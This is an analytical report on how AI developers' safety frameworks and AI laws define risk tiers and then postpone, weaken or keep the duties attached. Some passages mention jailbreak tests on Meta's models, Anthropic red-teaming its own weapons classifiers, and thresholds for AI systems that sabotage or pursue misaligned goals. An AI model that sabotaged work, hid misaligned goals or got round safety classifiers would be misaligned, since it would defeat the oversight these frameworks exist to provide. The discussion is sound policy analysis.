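The duty to protect a model from theft is looser. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could strip out its safeguards. Google therefore "recommends" a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it can approve a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models to the same standard. Google recommends the framework's highest level for an AI that could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team working on AI capabilities. It adds that the whole field must adopt this level.

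Google's promise is also narrower than the one made at Seoul, which covered development as well as release. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release, so it can keep developing a model and using it internally without them. Under the framework, further development of a model at a critical level depends only on security, with the exceptions just described.

Some revisions have loosened the framework, but in April 2026 Google raised the recommended security for three kinds of risk and added "tracked capability levels", a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds the new governance section thin.

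### Meta drops the word "stop"

Meta changed the instructions attached to its tiers when it replaced its first framework in April 2026. The table compares the headline instructions in Meta (2025) with those in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Tier | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
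| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

The substance changed less than the headings. Under the old version, Meta would pause work on a critical model while it investigated, and resume once it had identified adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it will continue only once it has put safeguards in place and validated them. The new version also broadens the definition of a critical model, from one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to include one whose further development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

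However, Meta no longer has to pause by default. Under the earlier instruction to "stop development", managers knew what to do when a model crossed the threshold. The new table lets them proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves them more to decide under pressure. Both versions limit Meta's security duty for critical models to what is "commercially practicable".

Meta's new framework includes some numbers that an outsider could check. In one example, a model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods to bypass its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of those attacks and still pass this part of the assessment. Meta offers the figures as an illustration and may change the tests.

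The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth to fourth place in its summer 2026 index. The index covers much more than frameworks, so the higher rank does not show what the institute thought of the new wording.

### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

A draft framework from xAI (2025) in February 2025 set specific capability thresholds but applied only to future models "not currently in development". According to SaferAI, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. It is unclear whether the draft covered Grok 4, since that depends on when xAI began developing the model.

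The current version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI promises that it "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it finds the risks acceptable, which is firmer wording about development than most of its rivals use. But the measures that follow are ones xAI "may" take, such as limiting some features to trusted users. It "may" also temporarily shut down a running system that makes a risk materially and unjustifiably more likely.

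The company also writes that it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but it doesn't list them or give numerical thresholds. This is the reverse of a hollowed tier, since xAI has a duty to hold back but hasn't published the threshold that would trigger it. Outsiders would find this duty about as hard to enforce as a threshold with no duty attached. The Seoul commitments had asked for thresholds that let people assess whether a breach had occurred.

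Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) mainly describes a process. Microsoft expects to revise it "significantly" and wrote it so that staff can apply new tests and safeguards as these improve. In the version SaferAI assessed, Microsoft committed to retesting models at least every six months and made the policy subject to internal audit. These are real duties, but they concern checking models more than restricting them.

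Amazon is similarly firm about procedure. If a model exceeds one of its critical thresholds, the testing team "will report" this to senior leaders, including the chief security officer. On the outcome, Amazon states an aim not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks. Its framework also has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards Amazon uses, and earned the best score of the twelve for measures to prevent theft. Amazon already sells secure computing to other companies, so it could draw on established practice. SaferAI gave both Amazon and Microsoft 25% or less on halting a project when safeguards fall short.

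### What SaferAI's scores measure

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially assessed most criteria, another initially assessed governance, and two more reviewed the results.

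Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Of the companies compared above, Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many points on criteria where at least one competitor had done better.

The scores are based on companies' written policies, so a company could score well while ignoring its promises, or badly because its policy is vague even though its internal practice is good. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on its tests, despite having promised to share such results. The scores also reflect whether a company has a threshold, but not whether the threshold is set at a sensible level. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company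 that came third with 24%. Several scores, including Meta's, are for versions that have since been replaced.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working. Besides changing "would" to "may", xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example, twice as fast. In September 2025 it removed the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates". It also replaced three named councils with "the appropriate governance function" and introduced the comparison with competitors' models.

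Google DeepMind (2025) said the same revision "sharpened" its definitions. Some of the new definitions may fit the feared harms better, but removing a number makes it harder for anyone outside Google to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.1 kept all three changes.

SaferAI does not infer that the companies became less safe, because a firm can simplify its public policy while improving its practices. There is also evidence that thresholds have changed companies' conduct. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened their safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests for biological misuse, adding security, release controls and real-time monitoring. Those safeguards cost money and can annoy legitimate users, so the companies did more than classify the risk.

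### When a threshold works as a signal

Companies also publish thresholds to persuade others that they are careful. Suppose this belief is worth 40 to a company because customers, employees and governments then treat it better. Keeping the duty costs a careful company 20, because it already does most of the work. It costs a careless company 60, because it has to build the safeguards from nothing and delay its releases.

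| State of the duty | Careful firm's gain | Careless firm's gain | Who adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 60 = −20 | Only the careful firm |
| Escape clause expected to apply half the time | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Both |
| Dropped | 40 | 40 | Both |

The label is therefore a costly signal only in the top row, and in the bottom row it gives no information about how careful a firm is. The middle row shows that a signal can fail long before a company deletes the duty. Here it fails once the careless firm thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of escaping the duty, because its expected cost then falls below 40.

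When outsiders notice that every firm has the label, they will stop paying 40 for it. If they know that half of all firms are careful, they might assume each labelled firm has a 50% chance of being careful and pay 20. The careful firm then earns no more from its label than the careless one, so it loses its commercial reason to keep spending 20 on safeguards. It may still maintain them because it fears the harm they are meant to prevent.

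Declaring that a model has reached a threshold complicates this because it also reveals what the model can do. A model that is dangerously good at finding software flaws is also useful to people who repair them. Suppose the declaration brings in new business worth 30. The careless firm now gains 10 even with the duty fully in force (40 + 30 − 60), so it declares too. Without the duty, it gains 70. But the declaration could also alarm customers or regulators, and a firm that expects the alarm to outweigh the new business has a reason to avoid testing too closely or to set its threshold high. EPA acted similarly when it delayed listing air pollutants.

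The model leaves out a good deal. Governments pressed companies to sign at Seoul, so some may have adopted frameworks to please them or to head off regulation. Outsiders can also read and compare the frameworks, as SaferAI did, and may learn something from the details even when they learn nothing from a framework's existence.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care, an older chemical industry programme, provides a test of what happens when firms can join without proving anything. Chemical companies faced intense public distrust after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme at the end of the 1980s. Members had to pledge to follow principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.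 In the early years they reported on their own progress, nobody outside the companies had to check it, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. They took the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of business.

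Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join. After the programme began, members cut pollution more slowly than non-members. This fits the bottom row of the table. The pattern of joining is worse than the model predicts, perhaps because dirtier firms had more to gain from a better reputation.

The companies chose whether to join, so a simple comparison cannot prove that membership caused the slower progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

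The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by about 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, so members may have kept the promises that served their own interests. If AI companies behave similarly, they will protect their model weights from thieves more reliably than they will delay a profitable release that puts outsiders at risk.

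### What outside audits add

In the signalling example, any firm with a duty carried it out. A careless firm might adopt the label and ignore the duty, which costs it nothing if nobody checks. Suppose an auditor catches 30% of such firms, and a firm that is caught loses the gain of 40 and pays a further 100 in penalties and lost business. Cheating then yields 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2 on average, so the careless firm does not adopt the label. Without the further penalty, it would expect to gain 28 and would adopt it.

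Firms must pass an outside audit to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and for the firms' choice to join. The auditors examined how a plant managed its environmental work but did not certify its pollution level, so even a fairly weak check may have helped. But ISO 14001 also differs from Responsible Care in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the audit's effect.

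Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Certain factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Gujarat's audits were compulsory and a regulator could punish the factories, so the result might not carry over to a voluntary scheme.

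By this standard, the AI frameworks that SaferAI assessed had weak checks. G42 promised annual outside audits of its compliance, but seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report independently and publish without suppression.

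## 2024 to 2026: high-risk AI categories in law with postponed or abandoned duties

AI companies mostly enforce their own risk thresholds. The EU's AI Act instead puts public authorities in charge of its high-risk category and lets them fine companies that break the rules. Most of the category's duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 or later.

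### What the high-risk category requires

The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels. The Act bans some uses, such as emotion recognition in workplaces. It attaches extensive duties to high-risk uses and lighter disclosure duties to others, such as chatbots. Most systems pose little or no risk and face no special rules.

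A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must manage risks, check the quality of the system's data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. It must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Companies that use, import or distribute these systems also have duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *Law delaying EU’s ‘high-risk’ AI rules finalised*.

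Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the legal requirements. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The developer of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so even the full high-risk regime would not require an independent audit before sale.

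A provider can also classify a system as not high-risk, even if its use is on the list, because the system performs only a minor task, such as preparing documents for a human decision. The provider must record its reasoning and register the system in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in 2025, but lawmakers kept a simplified version.

### What the 2026 law postponed, moved and kept

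The EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) on 8 July 2026. The table shows how it changed the main dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
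| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, as CMS notes. Developers can use an EU code of practice to show that they comply. The amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

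The high-risk category is nevertheless a hollowed tier for now, because officials and companies already use it while its duties are postponed. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying systems on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. Strictly speaking, the EU postponed the classification too, since the articles defining "high-risk" are in the part of the Act whose start date moved.

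AI safety components in machinery are still classed as high-risk, but the Act's duties no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, the day the duties for other products start. If the Commission is late, these components will have a high-risk label without the duties meant to accompany it. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, had warned that shifting AI rules into product laws could delay standards. Exempting AI in toys and medical devices also came up in the negotiations, but the final law moved only machinery.

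Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component because they thought the old wording covered too many systems. The new text excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, better performance or quality control unrelated to safety, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that plans a lift's stops to save electricity is excluded if a fault would only make people wait, but not if a fault could move the lift with its doors open.

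The exclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears. The law firm Paul Weiss likewise reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that calling a component a "performance optimiser" would not exclude it if a realistic failure could physically hurt someone.

Another change could replace some duties without weakening them. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that companies need not meet both sets of requirements. The Commission will make the technical judgement of whether the two sets are equivalent, but the law forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection.

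### A hiring tool sold in November 2027

Suppose a company develops a tool that ranks job applicants and first sells it to a retailer on 15 November 2027, seventeen days before the hiring rules start. Ranking job applicants is a listed high-risk use. But under the new Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027.

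The Act therefore does not require the developer to assess the tool, document how it works or check its training data for bias. The retailer is also exempt from the duties of users.

Under the official text on EUR-Lex, if a developer lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. The developer can keep selling them to new customers without certification as long as the design stays the same. For example, it could sell the November 2027 version to a hundred more retailers in 2032.

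The developer and its customers would still have to follow EU data protection law, and they could not use the tool to read employees' emotions, because the Act's bans apply to old systems too. If the developer intended the tool for public authorities, the developer and the authorities using it would have to comply with the high-risk rules by 2 August 2030. A city that buys such a tool in 2028 therefore has a reason to require compliance in the contract.

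The EU's exemption covers only the same type and model, so a rival that first sells a nearly identical tool on 3 December 2027 has to meet every duty from the start. The exemption is narrower than the 510(k) route for American medical devices, which can cover a rival's equivalent, but it still gives the early seller a cost advantage over later competitors.

### Which design changes would end the exemption

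According to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, a "significant change" means much the same as a "substantial modification". The Act defines the latter as a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this test to a similar hiring tool. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The table adapts his examples to the tool sold in November 2027. Its answers are likely outcomes, since neither a court nor the Commission has settled these questions.

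| What happens after 2 December 2027 | Do the high-risk duties start to apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the same version to more retailers | No |
| The developer fixes a bug without affecting the rankings | Probably not |
| A retailer changes the scoring weights in the tool's settings | Unclear |
| A retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, not only shop jobs | Unclear |
| The developer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Unclear, since the rankings of different groups may shift |
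| The developer replaces the underlying AI model and accuracy changes | Unclear, but more likely if the developer had not planned the change |
| A retailer adds analysis of applicants' videos and uses the tool to decide promotions | Probably yes |

In the last row, the retailer would normally become the provider and take on the duties because it made the change. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture among changes that may affect compliance, so some fairly ordinary engineering work could also end the exemption.

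The test is hard to apply to old systems because it compares a change with what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, and a tool sold in November 2027 may never have had one. A regulator could argue that the developer therefore foresaw nothing, so any change affecting compliance ends the exemption. The developer could reply that updates it had planned before the first sale were part of the original design. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

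A system can also start behaving differently without any change to its own design. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system gives each patient a risk score before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the first system's developer recalibrates the scores, the alarm system may work less well. An alarm system sold before August 2028 would apparently keep its exemption in that case.

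The exemption may discourage improvements. Suppose the developer of the hiring tool learns in 2029 that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Retraining might fix the problem, but it might also count as a significant change and make the developer meet every high-risk duty. If the developer left the tool alone, it would keep the exemption, although it and its customers could still face discrimination claims.

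An exemption will last only until the developer redesigns the product. Many AI tools change every few months, and a tool built on another company's model may have to change when that company withdraws the model.

### Does the delay reward early release?

Critics of the delay expect companies to rush high-risk systems to market before the duties apply. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, interviewed several of them in April, before lawmakers agreed on the final text. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the treatment of existing systems "a loophole" that encouraged companies to release the riskiest systems before the deadline, because those have the most duties to avoid. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the Act "indefinitely".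 Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply.

They are right about the incentive, as the hiring example shows. The size of the incentive is harder to judge, because Vranken's prediction depends on how many developers leave their designs unchanged. The original Act also exempted existing systems, with a cut-off in August 2026. The amendment gave developers of stand-alone systems another sixteen months to make a first sale and confirmed that a single sale exempts all later copies.

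Because of the delay, people who apply for jobs or loans in 2027 will also lack the protections they would have had under the original dates, even if no company hurries a product onto the market.

### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The main argument for the delay is that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires, and a regulator may disagree.

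The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Many national governments were also late setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. On the six-fact test, therefore, "who enforces it" and the details of "what they must do" were incomplete shortly before the duties were due to begin.

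Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs more than was justified. Industry had made a similar case. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) warned of a "compliance cliff" caused by missing standards and guidance. The trade association wanted the EU to pass the postponement quickly as a separate law, then take more time over substantive changes.

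The Commission had proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates let companies plan, and the duties will start without a further decision. FDA's deferral for Class III devices had no fixed end date.

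The disadvantage is that the duties will start even if the standards are missing. Fourteen months before the new deadline, the standards bodies had published only one document. If the others are not ready in time, industry could make the same argument for another extension, and the EU has already postponed its deforestation law twice.

The argument about standards is a good reason for some delay, but a weaker reason to permanently exempt systems sold in the meantime. Lawmakers could have given those systems their own later deadline, as they did for tools intended for public authorities. The justification given in Recital 177 is that the exemption avoids disrupting the market and gives companies legal certainty.

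Some critics object to the delay because they think the Act itself needs changing. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". On her view, the postponed duties will be just as unsuitable in December 2027.

### How companies use the label before its duties apply

The high-risk label already affects contracts. Paul Weiss advises developers of general-purpose AI systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contract terms. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the developer's own examples made such uses easy and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its chatbot as a way to sort CVs could not rely on a clause forbidding that use.

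The amended Act gives developers another reason to write such exclusions. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer normally has to provide documents, technical access and information about known faults. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not make this change. These rules take effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties, but a contract signed in 2026 may still be in force then.

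The high-risk label helps determine who will have to carry out a provider's duties. A recruitment firm that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether an employer also becomes a provider when its personnel staff ask a chatbot to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many companies that only use AI into providers.

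This is evidence of what lawyers recommend, but it is weak evidence of how many companies have rewritten their contracts or made their systems safer. Excluding high-risk uses may be sensible if the developer has not tested for them, but it may also leave customers responsible for a system they do not understand well.

The Commission also invites companies to meet the Act's main requirements early through a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact. Early compliance could protect people before 2027, but if nobody checks what members do, the scheme has the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

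### Colorado, Australia, South Korea and the United States

Colorado's 2024 AI law used the term "high-risk" for systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In August 2025 the state postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, partly to give legislators another session to revise it. The postponement left the definition of "high-risk" unchanged, much as the EU's postponement for hiring tools did.

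Australia dropped its proposed duties for high-risk AI before they became law. In September 2024, its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing and human oversight, and published a voluntary standard with similar content. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead. Companies can still use the idea of a high-risk setting when they assess their own systems, but the proposal never created a legal tier from which duties could later be removed.

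South Korea kept both the high-risk category and its duties but postponed the penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must manage risks, protect users and provide human oversight. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year, which had not ended by early December 2026.

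The South Korean duties are therefore legally binding, although the last of the six facts is partly missing. Customers can cite the law when they negotiate contracts. The maximum fine is so small that a large company may care more about its reputation or an official order to correct a fault. If so, the grace period matters less than it would under the EU's much larger fines.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the threshold as well as the reporting duty, so the federal tier did not outlast the duty attached to it.

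The federal order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in state law, where California's Senate Bill 53 uses it to define a "frontier model". A company that had built a system to count its training operations under the federal order could reuse that system in California.

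## 2023 to 2026: what Anthropic's thresholds require

The EU and Colorado had to pass new laws to postpone their high-risk duties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can change its safety policy with its own board's approval, and has revised it eight times since September 2023. The biggest revision, in February 2026, kept thresholds for dangerous capabilities but turned some of their duties into recommendations for the whole industry. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of those thresholds, which tested the remaining duties.

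### The original promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 every Claude model needed only ASL-2, a basic set of protections, while a more dangerous model would need ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

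By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the pause followed from the company's promise to specify the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached it. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards, so it would have had to keep its models below the thresholds that required them until it had.

Anthropic also decided in advance that if tests could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It activated ASL-3 on this basis in May 2025, as a precaution. The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block material about chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. That is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist and are good evidence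 that a threshold changed what a developer did.

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause had an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic had also relaxed parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and concluding that the short interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. It argued that people seeking help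 with weapons were more likely to trick a model than to steal it. That is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated it.

### Four thresholds before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table compares both with the closest requirement in version 2.2.

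| Threshold in version 3.0 | Duty in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protection against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protection | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
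| Helping expert teams to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | ASL-4 protection, not yet defined | Extend ASL-3 protection to more uses; advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage | No separate threshold; a written case on misaligned goals once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
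| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | At least ASL-4 security against theft by states, and probably a case on misaligned goals | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment tests, better testing of safeguards, and reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that state-backed attackers, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, probably with security near level 4 |

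The duty in the first row is still mandatory. Protection against theft by states is the clearest example of a duty that became a recommendation. Anthropic now recommends that the industry meet something close to RAND's level 4, the second-highest on its five-level security scale, for the second and fourth thresholds. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan for the fourth threshold promises only to try to improve security through ambitious "moonshot" research.

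Version 2.2 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and listed cyberattacks as a danger that might need a threshold later. Version 3.0 has no threshold for any of these.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for an AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. That also ended the duty to have ASL-3 security for such a model and to show that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so some of the written case remained.

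### New duties to publish

Version 3.0 added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed each threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

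These reports have revealed things that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap shows that a safeguard can fail while the policy still requires it, and the public learned of it because Anthropic had bound itself to report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first.

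In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", but it has met some of them. One, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with five months of results from outsiders. This is weaker evidence than a passed audit because Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. Still, setting a public goal with a date seems to have led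 Anthropic to do the work.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards determine how fast AI advances. The company that pauses can no longer do safety research on the best models and loses its influence over other developers. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

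The argument is strong if the other developers would continue at the same speed. But a leading company's progress can also speed up its rivals, in which case a pause would slow more than one firm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The effect of a single pause is therefore an empirical question, and Anthropic offered no estimate.

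The company also gave three practical reasons, the first of which was that its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

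Secondly, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress. Thirdly, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 to the industry. But Anthropic had warned in version 2.2 that the top research threshold might need more than ASL-4 security, so level 5 still had some relevance.

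If a threshold is vague, a company that must judge for itself whether it has crossed the line, and stop work if it has, will find reasons to think it has not, much as EPA put off listing air pollutants. Anthropic admits to a similar temptation to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but says it decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### Reactions to the end of the pause

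Holden Karnofsky, who argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, supported the rewrite. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He was not working at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

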